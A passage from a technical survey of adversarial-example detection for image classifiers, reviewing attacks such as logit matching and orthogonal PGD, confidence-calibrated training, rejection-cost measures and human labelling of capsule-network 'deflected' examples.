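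Next they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and then training it on 1,000 of the new attacked images and 1,000 ordinary ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of those from a new attack on it. It had learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on, but the attacker could still find others.

Hosseini and colleagues experimented with only one ordinary network and one kind of detector, which is too little to support their conclusion that statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to work less well on a classifier trained to resist attacks, because earlier research had found it hard to make such a classifier's logits match those of another class.

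### Finding a point between the two tests

The detector by Yu and colleagues needed a different attack. Yu and colleagues' own adaptive attack combined four objectives: fooling the classifier, resisting noise, and passing two versions of the step-counting test. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that one search could satisfy all four.

They also found that the detector's step count was a poor measure of an image's distance from the boundary. Standard PGD takes fixed-size steps, but Yu and colleagues' version scaled each step to the gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when it is undecided.

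The new attack starts by making a high-confidence adversarial example x′ from the original image x. It then searches along the straight line between them:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

The blend runs from the original image at α = 0 to the full adversarial example at α = 1. If a blend resists noise but is too far from the boundary, the attacker lowers α. If it is close enough to the boundary but fails the noise test, the attacker raises α. Each trial halves the remaining search range. If a blend fails both tests, the attacker starts again with a new x′.

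Within the original budget, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked images. Some images on the line passed both tests, which Yu and colleagues had thought were in conflict.

The blends also make the doubts about the large budget less important. Tramèr and colleagues found that α sometimes had to be below 0.0001. With a budget of 0.1, no pixel value in such a blend differs from the original by more than 0.00001, far less than one brightness step. The true label can't have changed. (An attacker couldn't save such a blend as a standard image file, however, because rounding to whole brightness steps would restore the original.)

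Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues reported asking a panel to label their images. Hosseini and colleagues described the changes as imperceptible and showed examples, while Tramèr and colleagues relied on the defenders' perturbation budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a budget of 8/255 does not guarantee an unchanged label. But logit matching fooled an ordinary classifier on every image, and changed labels are unlikely to explain that result because the true class of nearly every image would have had to change.

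### Orthogonal PGD: two goals without wasted changes

Each of these attacks depended on the details of one detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, looked for a method that would work on many. The usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum,

(classifier's loss for the target class) + λ × (detector's score)

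where λ sets how much evading the detector counts. If λ is too high, the attacker may end up with a frog that the detector accepts easily but that the classifier still calls a frog. If λ is too low, the classifier answers "truck" but the detector rejects the image. In both cases the attacker has spent too much of the budget on one goal. The best value of λ can also change during the search.

Their first method, selective PGD, works on one goal at a time. Each step moves the image towards the label "truck" if the classifier does not yet assign it, and otherwise lowers the detector's score. The two goals often conflict, so one step can undo the last.

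Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other goal. Let c be the direction that most increases the classifier's preference for "truck", and g the direction that most lowers the detector's score. When it is the detector's turn, the attacker moves along

v = g − ((g · c) / (c · c)) c

Suppose an image has two pixels, c is (1, 0) and g is (−1, 2). Following g would darken the first pixel, but the attacker's goal for the classifier requires brightening it. The formula gives v = (0, 2), so the attacker leaves the first pixel unchanged and brightens the second. A small step in this direction lowers the detector's score and barely changes the classifier's loss.

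Bryniarski and colleagues tried these methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They chose a random wrong class for each image and counted a success only if the classifier gave that class and the detector accepted the image. The table gives success rates at a false alarm rate of 5%, using the better of the two methods:

| Detector | What it looks for | Earlier attacks | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 |
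|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of patterns planted in training to lure attackers | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activity in the network's dense layers | Up to 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | Up to 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | Odd relationships between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

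At the larger budget, about 8/255, the attacks reduced all four defended classifiers to 0% accuracy with 0% detection. Even when the detectors' thresholds were strict enough to reject half of all ordinary images, between 62% and 98% of attacks succeeded at this budget.

The steganalysis result is somewhat less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector, replacing its classifier with a small neural network and using only the simpler of its two sets of pixel statistics. They also tested it on ImageNet, whereas they tested the other three detectors on CIFAR-10.

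Bryniarski and colleagues asked the researchers who developed the Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis detectors to check the attacked images, and both groups confirmed that the attacks had worked. This ruled out mistakes in the code but did not test how people would label the images. They assumed the true labels were unchanged because the perturbation budget was small.

At a perturbation limit of 0.01, it is fairly safe to assume that the true label has not changed. No pixel value changes by more than two and a half brightness steps, and the L2 change to a CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.55, half of what was needed to evade the dropout detector in 2017. The smaller limit did make the attack harder, and success against one detector fell from 100% to 83%. The attacks that still succeeded are strong evidence that a detector can accept a wrong answer when the true label has not changed.

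### Detectors from 2026

New detectors often combine several signals. AEGIS, a 2026 system by Boughdiri and colleagues, uses one network to sort images into clean images and five types of attack. It then flips, blurs or otherwise alters the image and measures how much the classifier's predictions and internal activity change. A final network uses these measurements to decide whether the image is clean and to estimate its own uncertainty.

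Boughdiri and colleagues reported that AEGIS achieved a detection score (AUROC) of 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the classifier, but the attacks they describe aim only to make the classifier wrong while keeping the image natural, with no term for evading AEGIS. The score therefore measures how well AEGIS recognises the types of attack it was designed for, an easier test that many of the 2017 detectors also passed. They list adaptive attacks of unfamiliar types among the remaining risks.

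Kalita and Singh considered an attacker who knows the detector. To compute their 2026 score, they apply six mild changes to an image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. The score averages the share of changes that leave the classifier's answer the same and 1 minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six changes leave the answer the same and the confidence moves by 0.2 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.80) / 2, or about 0.82.

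Under a standard PGD attack with a budget of 2/255, the score was higher for the clean image than for its attacked version in 83% of pairs, while confidence was higher for the clean image in 37%. Attacked images with high confidence were therefore often unstable under small changes.

Kalita and Singh also proved that a change can alter the answer only if the top class's lead is at most √2 times the length of the resulting change in the logits. For example, if a slight rotation moves the logits by a distance of 5, it can't overturn a lead of more than about 7.1. An attacker can therefore make an answer more stable by increasing its lead, as long as the logits don't also become more sensitive to the six changes.

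They found that an attacker who penalises unstable predictions during the search can evade the detector, but with a much lower success rate. This detector seems harder for an informed attacker to evade than most of the earlier ones. Some of the difficulty may come from the search, since adding a penalty to the main objective can waste the budget, as Bryniarski and colleagues described. An attack that handled the two goals separately might succeed more often.

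## Classifiers trained to be unsure about altered inputs

Ordinary classifiers learn only from unaltered images, so their training does not lower their confidence in altered ones. A defender can change the training instead of adding a more elaborate detector. If a classifier learned to give "truck" a high probability only when an image shows a truck, the third step of the argument would hold, and a plain confidence threshold would stop the attacker.

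### Confidence after adversarial training

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017, runs PGD on the training images while the network learns, and teaches the network to give the altered images their original labels. The method is meant to produce correct answers, but Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* that it should also make confident mistakes rare.

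Let L be the average loss when an attacker picks the worst permitted version of every image. The loss on an image is −ln(p_y), where p_y is the probability of the right class. If a wrong class reaches a probability of τ, the right class has at most 1 − τ left, so the loss is at least −ln(1 − τ). A low average leaves room for only so many losses of that size:

share of images with a confident mistake within the budget ≤ L / (−ln(1 − τ))

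If the average loss L is 0.5, at most 72% of images can lead to a mistake with a confidence of 0.5 or more, 22% to one with 0.9 or more, and 11% to one with 0.99 or more. In practice, a defender has to estimate L by running an attack, and the estimate will be too low if the attack is weak.

Wu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with a budget of about 0.03. They took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly and searched for the most confident mistake near each one, trying every wrong class from ten starting points. The table gives the share of images with a mistake:

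| Budget | No detector | Accepted at τ = 0.90 | Accepted at τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

At the smallest budget, the robust network's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well. For an ordinary network at the same budget, even a threshold of 0.99 lowered the share only from 99.3% to 98.9%. But at a budget of 0.030, most of the robust network's mistakes passed a threshold of 0.90. The detector also rejected some correctly classified clean images, accepting between 87% and 90% of them at a threshold of 0.90 and only about three-quarters at 0.99.

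An earlier test in the same paper had given a more favourable result. With a budget of 0.03, a different attack found mistakes with a confidence of at least 0.9 on 26 of 300 images for the robust network, compared with 277 for an ordinary network. From this, Wu and colleagues calculated, at a 90% confidence level, that the true share for the robust network was at most 19%. Their stronger search then found a share of 29.7%. The calculation allowed for chance in the choice of images but not for mistakes the earlier attack had missed.

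They also tried to correct altered images instead of rejecting them. For each image, they searched the surrounding region for the most confident answer and used it, much like the slow classifier in Tramèr's proof. With a budget of 0.010 for both the attack and the search, this corrected 94 of 352 misclassified images. For another 208, the right answer had the second-highest confidence, so the search had found a more confident wrong answer nearby.

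Wu and colleagues suspected that a budget of 0.03 was too large for this kind of training. They suggested training the network to classify inputs correctly only within a small region, perhaps 0.01, and to have low confidence outside it.

### A target that fades with distance

In 2020 Stutz and colleagues built a similar idea into a method they called confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their usual labels. The other half consists of images altered by PGD-Conf, the attack that maximises the confidence in a wrong class. For these, the network learns to output a mixture of the original label and a uniform distribution over the K classes:

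target = λ × (original label) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖ / ε))^ρ

Here ‖δ‖ is the L-infinity size of the change, and ρ sets how quickly the weight on the original label falls as the change grows. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. With ten classes and no change, the target for the right class is 1. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and the target for the right class is 0.41. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is 0.101, compared with 0.0999 for each of the other classes. The network is therefore trained to give all classes nearly equal probability well before the change reaches the edge of the permitted region.

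Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to be fully confident up to the largest perturbation used in training, and a confident wrong answer can begin just beyond it. A CCAT network already spreads its probability evenly across the classes at that limit, and tends to keep doing so further out. Stutz and colleagues illustrated this by gradually blending an MNIST 2 into a 7. The CCAT network soon became undecided and regained confidence only near the 7, while a network with ordinary adversarial training was confident throughout. Gal and Smith's theorem requires low confidence everywhere except close to real examples.

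### When one budget contains both classes

Stutz and colleagues also described a small problem that ordinary adversarial training can't solve. The input x is either 0, which always belongs to class B, or ε, which always belongs to class A. An attacker with a budget of ε can turn either input into the other. Suppose 70% of the data are at x = 0.

Adversarial training scores the network on its worst output within the budget. The network should therefore output B at both x = 0 and x = ε for inputs that start at x = 0, and A at both points for inputs that start at x = ε. The best compromise is to give B a probability of 0.7 everywhere. This misclassifies every input in class A, which is 30% of the data, even without an attack. In general, the error rate equals the share of the rarer class, and mixing clean examples into the training doesn't reduce it.

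CCAT gives an input moved by the full budget a target of one half for each class. At x = 0, the training data consists of the original B inputs, with a weight of 0.7, and the moved A inputs, with a weight of 0.3. Half of that 0.3 counts towards B, so the network gives B a probability of 0.85. Likewise, at x = ε it gives A a probability of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so it classifies both inputs correctly. If p is the share of data at x = 0, the proposition guarantees this result whenever λ at the full budget is below both p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. CCAT's formula makes λ zero at the full budget, so the condition always holds if both inputs occur.

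In this example, the third step of the argument is true, but the standard score still ranks the worse network higher. An attacker who moves x = 0 to x = ε changes its true label to A. The CCAT network correctly predicts A, but the score counts this as an error. If the threshold is low enough to accept both clean inputs, CCAT has a robust error of 100% even though it is never wrong. The adversarially trained network, which always predicts B, has a robust error of only 30%.

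### Results on images

In 2020, Stutz and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset, using thresholds that accepted 99% of correctly classified clean images. The table gives the confidence-thresholded robust error, which counts accepted mistakes among the images with any accepted version. In the border attack, the attacker can repaint only a frame two pixels wide on MNIST, or three on the other datasets.

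| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (used in training) | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| MNIST, border | 87.7% | 73.7% | 0.2% |
| SVHN, 0.03 (used in training) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, border | 78.7% | 33.6% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 (used in training) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
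| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, border | 96.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

(The paper's text gives 67.9% instead of 68.4% for CIFAR-10, which matches its figure for a clean acceptance rate of 98%.)

CCAT clearly beat adversarial training on SVHN, and on MNIST when the attack differed from the one used in training. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse at the perturbation budget used in training and hardly better at twice that budget. But it was more accurate on clean images, where 6.7% of its accepted answers were wrong, compared with 15.5% after adversarial training.

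The classifier still makes mistakes under this method. PGD-Conf alone gave the CCAT networks a robust error of 91% on SVHN and 95% on CIFAR-10 without a threshold, and 38.5% and 63.0% with one. On MNIST, ordinary PGD found a mistake on every image, but so few of the mistakes were confident that the error among accepted images was 0.2%. That test by itself would have made the defence look almost perfect, but PGD-Conf raised the error to about 7%.

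Even the adaptive attacks probably missed some mistakes. On SVHN, the 39.1% error combines many runs that found mistakes on different images. The best single run reached only 23.6%, so further runs might have found more mistakes. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, later reported a 24.5% error for CCAT on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, about twice the earlier figure. Their measure also counts clean images that the detector rejects, but these made up only 1.8%.

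Stutz and colleagues also started attacks from random noise, within the usual budget. An ordinary network's detector accepted 100% of the resulting images on MNIST, 87% on SVHN and 83% on CIFAR-10. This fits the finding by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can be very confident far from their training data. The CCAT detectors accepted none on any dataset.

### Whether the accepted mistakes had changed class

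Stutz and colleagues scored the altered images against their original labels, not against labels from human judges. The robust errors of 7.4%, 39.1% and 68.4% therefore don't measure how many of the accepted images had really changed class.

The border attack gives some indirect evidence. A three-pixel frame on a CIFAR-10 picture leaves the central 26 by 26 pixels untouched, about two-thirds of the image. The attack turned 57% of the CIFAR-10 images into accepted mistakes, not counting those the network had already misclassified. A few pictures may have depended on something at the edge, but most must have kept their true label, so CCAT did not make the third step true on CIFAR-10.

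On SVHN the same figure was only 1%, and most of the evidence against CCAT comes from the ordinary L-infinity attack, with changes of up to eight brightness steps. Bartoldson and colleagues found in 2024 that about 11% of successful attacks with a similar limit had moved a CIFAR-10 image into the class the classifier chose. If the share were similar for SVHN, most of the mistakes CCAT accepted would still be real, but we can't infer that share with much confidence from a different dataset and network.

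MNIST is harder to judge. Tramèr and colleagues changed the true label of 88% of the digits they edited by hand within a budget of 0.4, yet the attacks by Stutz and colleagues found mistakes that the detector accepted on only 11.9% of images. Either these attacks missed most of the available edits, or the detector rejected altered digits that people could have read. It probably rejected many of them, because a redrawn digit with faint traces of the old strokes lies between two ordinary digits, where CCAT trains the classifier to have low confidence.

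### Estimating the probability of the right class

CCAT lowers the confidence itself, while Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, kept the confidence as it was and trained a second score to use alongside it. They began with the "true confidence", the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, even when it predicts a different one. If a classifier gives a picture of a frog probabilities of 0.80 for "truck" and 0.15 for "frog", its confidence is 0.80 and its true confidence is 0.15.

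Among answers with a confidence above one half, true confidence, the probability given to the correct class, perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If the answer is right, true confidence equals confidence, so it is also above one half. If the answer is wrong, the correct class gets at most the remaining probability, which is less than one half. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under a PGD attack, a plain confidence threshold raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.2%, while a threshold on true confidence would have raised it to 88.8%.

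Computing true confidence requires knowing the right class, so a deployed system has to estimate it. Pang and colleagues added a small network that reads the classifier's features and outputs a number A between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

R = c × A

where c is the ordinary confidence. Ideally A is the true confidence divided by c. This is 1 for a right answer and 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, for the frog.

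Their theorem says how accurate A has to be. Suppose it is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, for some ξ below 1, and the detector accepts only images with c above 1/(2 − ξ). Then R is above one half for every right answer and below it for every wrong one:

- If the answer is right, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so R is more than (1 − ξ/2) / (2 − ξ) = 1/2.
- If the answer is wrong, the true confidence is at most 1 − c, so R is at most 1 − c + cξ/2 = 1 − c(2 − ξ)/2, which is less than 1/2.

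For ξ = 0.2, the confidence must exceed 0.56 and A's error must be at most 0.1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that A will be this accurate on an image an attacker has chosen. An attacker can look for images on which the small network is also wrong, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those. Pang and colleagues acknowledged that only about half of the attacked images in one of their tests met the conditions.

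In practice the gain was small. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, and with thresholds that rejected at most 5% of correctly classified images, accuracy on accepted images was 58.2% with rectified confidence and 57.3% with plain confidence. Better classifiers have since brought a much larger improvement. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 reached 73.7% at the same budget without any detector.

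Pang and colleagues also designed attacks on the classifier and the detector together. Five of these attacks combined two goals in a weighted sum, such as fooling the classifier and raising R. Each ran for 500 steps from ten starting points. Rectified confidence still performed better than plain confidence. The attack that tried every wrong class was stronger than the simplest one, reducing the accuracy of plain confidence to 52.2%, compared with 56.7% under the simplest attack. These weighted sums have the weakness that Bryniarski and colleagues described, so a stronger attack may exist.

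In another test on CIFAR-10, fooling only the classifier took an average L2 change of 0.87. Also raising R above the median for training images took 3.28, compared with 2.4 and 2.7 for two other detectors. The median is an unusually strict threshold, since a typical clean image has only an even chance of passing it. A change of 3.28 is about fifteen brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly, and nearly twice the largest L2 change possible in Bartoldson and colleagues' test, where 28% of successful attacks produced images that no longer fitted their original label. Some of the evasions in this test may therefore have changed the true label, but the distances don't show how many.

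Pang and colleagues define "true confidence" using an image's original label, so the name is misleading for images whose true label has changed. If an image of a frog is altered until it really shows a truck, "true confidence" still measures the probability of "frog", and the training teaches the detector to reject the correct answer, "truck".

They also retested CCAT on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on accepted images was 51.7% under PGD, but an attack that targeted several wrong classes cut this to 34.2%. That error of 65.8% is close to the 66.0% that Stutz and colleagues found at a clean acceptance rate of 95%, although the two groups used different networks. Adding rectified confidence raised the accuracy only to 36.5%.

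### The cost of rejecting slightly altered images

All these measures treat the rejection of an altered image as harmless, but Chen and colleagues objected in 2023 that it often isn't. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. An attacker who can't cause a confident mistake might settle for forcing that handover.

CCAT was very easy to disrupt in this way. On MNIST it rejected only 1.8% of clean images, but Chen and colleagues found that 99.3% of clean images had a version within 0.02 of the original that it did reject. A change of 0.02 is about five brightness steps, far too small to alter a digit's label. CCAT's training target explains the result. With a budget of 0.4, the target for the right class falls to 0.64 at a change of 0.02, which is already below the threshold of 0.85 that Stutz and colleagues used on MNIST.

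Chen and colleagues therefore gave each rejection a cost that depends on r, the distance from the original image. It is highest for a clean image and never increases as r grows. One version, the ramp, is

cost of rejection = (1 − r/ε)^t

For each test image, the attacker can try to cause a wrong answer, which adds a loss of 1, or a rejection, which adds a loss of this amount. The total robust loss is the average of the largest loss the attacker can cause on each image. With t = 1 and a budget of 0.4, rejecting an image at a distance of 0.02 adds a loss of 0.95. CCAT's total robust loss on MNIST would therefore be at least 0.94, although its error was only 24.5% when rejecting altered images added no loss.

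How heavily to penalize rejection depends on the application, so they also proposed a curve that covers many cases. For each fraction α of the budget ε, rejecting an image altered by at most α × ε counts as an error, but for larger changes only a wrong answer counts. At α = 0, a detector can reject every altered image without penalty, while at α = 1 every rejection is an error and the measure is the usual robust error.

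They then proved that rejection can still be useful. Take any two-class classifier and reject every input within δ × ε of its decision boundary. The new system's error at a point α on the curve is at most the original classifier's robust error at a budget of

ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε )

Suppose the budget is 8/255, δ = 1/4 and α = 1/2. The system may then reject only changes larger than 4/255, and its error is no higher than the original classifier's at 6/255. If rejecting altered images carries no penalty (α = 0), the best choice is δ = 1/2, which halves the budget, as in Tramèr's proof. A wider rejection zone protects against large changes but rejects more of the small ones, and Chen and colleagues showed that no method can avoid this trade-off in the worst case.

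They used the analysis to design a defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). In their 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, CPR reduced the total robust loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under attacks that included types not used in training.

A penalty for refusing to answer that shrinks with distance from the original image suits images near the ground-truth boundary, where refusing may be the best a classifier can do. But if an altered 3 has become a 5, answering "5" still incurs the same penalty as any other wrong answer.

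## Deflected examples: what people see in inputs that evade detection

The robust errors for CCAT don't measure how many of the accepted images had really changed class. Measuring that requires showing people the images that got past a detector. If people see the attacker's target class, the image is a deflected example and the classifier's answer is right.

Most of the direct evidence comes from detectors that use a network to redraw the input as a member of the predicted class, and reject the input if the two images don't match. These detectors don't use a confidence threshold, so the evidence applies only indirectly to detectors that do.

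### Redrawing the predicted class

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, built a detector of this kind on a capsule network. The last layer of an ordinary network computes one number for each class. A capsule network instead has a small group of units for each class, called a capsule, which outputs a vector. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates how likely the class is to be present. Its direction describes how the example looks, such as its pose.

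A second network generates an image from the vector of the predicted class, with all the other capsules set to zero. It is trained to reproduce the input. The detector measures the L2 distance between the input and the generated image, and rejects the input if the distance is above a threshold. Frosst and colleagues set the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5%.

In one example, an attack alters a 6 so that the network labels it "1". The picture drawn from the "1" capsule looks more like a 1 than the altered image does, and this mismatch reveals the attack.

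An attacker who knows about the detector has to make the altered image match the second network's drawing. If that network could draw only convincing 1s from the "1" capsule, any altered image that passed would have to be close to a convincing 1. This would provide a mechanism for the third step of the argument, which a confidence threshold does not. But the second network is trained only on the vectors that ordinary images produce, so an attacker may be able to find an unusual vector for the "1" capsule from which it draws a 6.

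### The first examples

Frosst and colleagues attacked their own detector with repeated small steps that raised the probability of the target class and reduced the distance between the input and the redrawn picture. They tried this on ten random SVHN images with 0 as the target class, and several of the results looked like 0s. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they used trousers as the target. Only the images made against the capsule network came to look like trousers, and the attack never turned a shoe into trousers.

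The budget may explain some of this. In their ordinary attacks, Frosst and colleagues allowed a total change equal to the step size times the number of steps. The redrawing attack took 100 steps of 0.01, so under the same rule any pixel could take any value, and the attacker could draw a 0 over the original digit. Frosst and colleagues also doubted that the method would carry over to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where two pictures of similar things can be far apart in L2 distance.

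Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) developed the idea further in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. Their attack alternates between a PGD step towards the target class and a step that brings the image closer to its redrawn picture, while keeping the total change within the budget. They tried it on a capsule network and two ordinary networks, all with the same kind of detector. One ordinary network redraws the image from a group of units reserved for the predicted class, and the other from all the units in the same layer.

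The table gives the undetected rate for randomly chosen target classes, at a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Dataset | Capsule network | Ordinary, predicted class's units | Ordinary, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34% | 68% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 84% | 88% |
| SVHN | 79% | 98% | 99% |

The attack's success against the capsule network depended heavily on how similar the original and target classes looked. The ordinary networks showed no such pattern. Qin and colleagues displayed a random sample of undetected SVHN attacks with 0 as the target and a budget of 25/255. Many of the images made to attack the capsule network looked like 0s, which rarely happened with ordinary networks. In the researchers' view, a detector that accepts such an image is arguably behaving correctly.

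The detector probably did little to produce these 0s. In the tests behind the table, the attack on SVHN fooled the capsule network on 82% of images, and 79% also passed the detector, so the detector stopped very few of them. The resemblance more likely came from optimizing the attack to match the redrawn picture, or from the features the capsule network had learned.

### Three checks on the redrawn picture

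Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the term "deflected" and a stronger system. They added capsules for the background and trained the network to give the redrawn picture the same label as the input. The system rejects an image if any of three detectors does:

- The global threshold detector rejects an image that is too far from the picture redrawn from the predicted class, as in the earlier work.
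- The local best detector rejects an image if another class's capsule redraws it more accurately.
- The cycle-consistency detector runs the classifier on the redrawn picture and rejects the image if the label changes.

In an example from the paper, PGD alters a 4 so that the network labels it "3". But the network gives the label "4" to the picture redrawn from the "3" capsule, so the cycle-consistency detector rejects the image. Finding a "3" vector that draws a 4 is therefore no longer enough to evade detection. The network must also label the redrawn picture "3", which might happen because that picture is itself an adversarial example.

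The extra training was necessary for this check. In a network without it, the cycle-consistency detector rejected 33% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images.

To attack the whole system, Qin and colleagues alternated PGD steps towards the target class t with steps that reduce

L = α₁ · ‖r_t − x′‖ − α₂ · (average of ‖r_k − x′‖ over k ≠ t) + α₃ · (classifier's loss for class t on r_t)

where r_k is the picture redrawn from the capsule for class k. The terms correspond to the three detectors in the order listed above. They set α₁ to 1, α₂ to 0 and α₃ to 20, so the attack makes no direct attempt to evade the local best detector. Raising α₂ made the attack weaker, possibly because all the redrawn pictures depend on the same background capsules, so making the others worse also spoils the one that has to match.

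On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the undetected rate was 28.9%. For comparison, the paper quotes rates of 97.8% and 98.4% for Roth's noise test and a variant in which a trained classifier makes the decision. Hosseini and colleagues, who built the variant, defeated both detectors in 2019.

Much of that difference comes from the classifier rather than the detectors. The attack made the capsule network output the target class on only 46.8% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the attacks on the other two systems fooled their classifier almost every time. The three detectors cut the capsule network's undetected rate from 46.8% to 28.9%, so about 62% of the successful attacks got past them.

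The attack may also have missed some mistakes. Each step changed pixel values by 0.01, nearly a third of the CIFAR-10 budget, so the search was coarse. Qin and colleagues checked that the success rate had almost levelled off after 200 steps and reached 100% with budgets above 50/255, but an attack that succeeds with large changes can still miss small changes that would also work.

### What people saw in the SVHN images

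In 2020 Qin and colleagues also had paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk label 1,500 SVHN images. Five workers labelled each image with a digit from 0 to 9, with no time limit and without knowing the purpose of the study. If an image contained several digits, they labelled the one closest to the centre.

Some of the images were unaltered. Others were attacks that had fooled the capsule network and passed its detectors, and the rest were attacks that had fooled an ordinary network without a detector. Both sets of attacks included "white-box" attacks, made with a copy of the target network, and "black-box" attacks, made on a substitute by an attacker who knew only the target network's design. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

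People assigned 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network to the target class, compared with 14.3% of the black-box attacks on the ordinary network. Each of the five sets of images probably contained about 300, so chance can't explain such a large gap. This is the strongest direct evidence for deflection, partly because the judges had no stake in the result.

A change of 16 brightness steps can alter a digit in a low-contrast photograph. If a digit is 32 steps darker than the wall behind it, an attacker can make it disappear by lightening the digit by 16 and darkening the wall by 16. With a partial change, the attacker can fade one stroke and faintly draw another.

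It isn't clear what the 69.7% is a share of. The paper's description of the study suggests that the figure covers only images on which all five people agreed, but the conclusion gives it as a share of all undetected black-box attacks. For example, if all five people agreed on 60 of 100 undetected images and chose the target class for 42 of them, that would be 70% of the agreed images but only 42% of the total. If the published figure does cover only agreed images, then in the other 30% all five people saw a digit other than the one the classifier chose, and the detectors would have accepted real mistakes.

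The figure also comes from black-box attackers, who are less capable than white-box attackers. White-box attacks produced fewer deflected examples. One likely reason is that a black-box attack has to work on both the substitute network and the real one. If an image has become a 0, both networks will probably label it "0", whereas a pattern that exploits a quirk of the substitute may have no effect on the real network. Counting only successful black-box attacks therefore favours images that have changed class. But the argument that evasion changes the true label must also hold for white-box attacks, which went undetected about twice as often.

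The comparison with the ordinary network leaves the cause of deflection uncertain. That network had no capsules or detectors, and the attacks on it used plain PGD, with no attempt to match a redrawn picture. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. Repeating the labelling with an ordinary network that had its own redrawing detector would have helped to separate their effects.

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues selected one deflected example per class at a budget of 25/255, about three times the usual budget. They reported that images attacked at this budget were much harder to identify than clean ones but did not reliably resemble the target class. Many had apparently become unclear without coming to look like another class. At 8/255, where the undetected rate was 28.9%, most of these undetected images probably still showed their original class.

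### The vote attack

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, argued that capsule networks had looked more robust than they were. In a capsule network, each capsule in an earlier layer "votes" on what the vector for each class should be. A routing procedure combines the votes over several rounds, giving more weight to those that agree with the combined result. An attacker's gradient has to pass back through all these rounds, and Gu and colleagues suspected that this obscures which changes to the input would help the attacker.

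Their attack skips the routing and uses PGD to push a plain average of the votes towards a wrong class. They then run the resulting image through the complete network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, ordinary PGD reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 17.3%, and the vote attack reduced it to 4.8%. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero under PGD. The capsule network in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* had a different design, but some of its resistance may have had the same cause.

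Gu and colleagues then added the step that matches the redrawn picture and attacked the 2019 detector, though not the later system with three detectors. The table gives the undetected rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. These attacks could aim for any wrong class, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for random targets:

| Dataset | Attack through the routing | Vote attack |
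|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| SVHN | 94.7% | 96.8% |

The vote attack found more undetected images on every dataset, but we can't tell from this how many were real mistakes. Gu and colleagues agreed that some undetected images had changed class. In a random sample of SVHN attacks with a budget of 12/255, some digits had turned into the target digit, but others, such as large or thin-stroked ones, had not. Images from the two attacks looked much the same.

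The target class in that selection was 0, as it was in the SVHN examples from 2018 and 2019. A 6, an 8 or a 9 already contains most of a 0, so changing a digit's class may be harder than these examples suggest.

### Confidence based on a model of each digit

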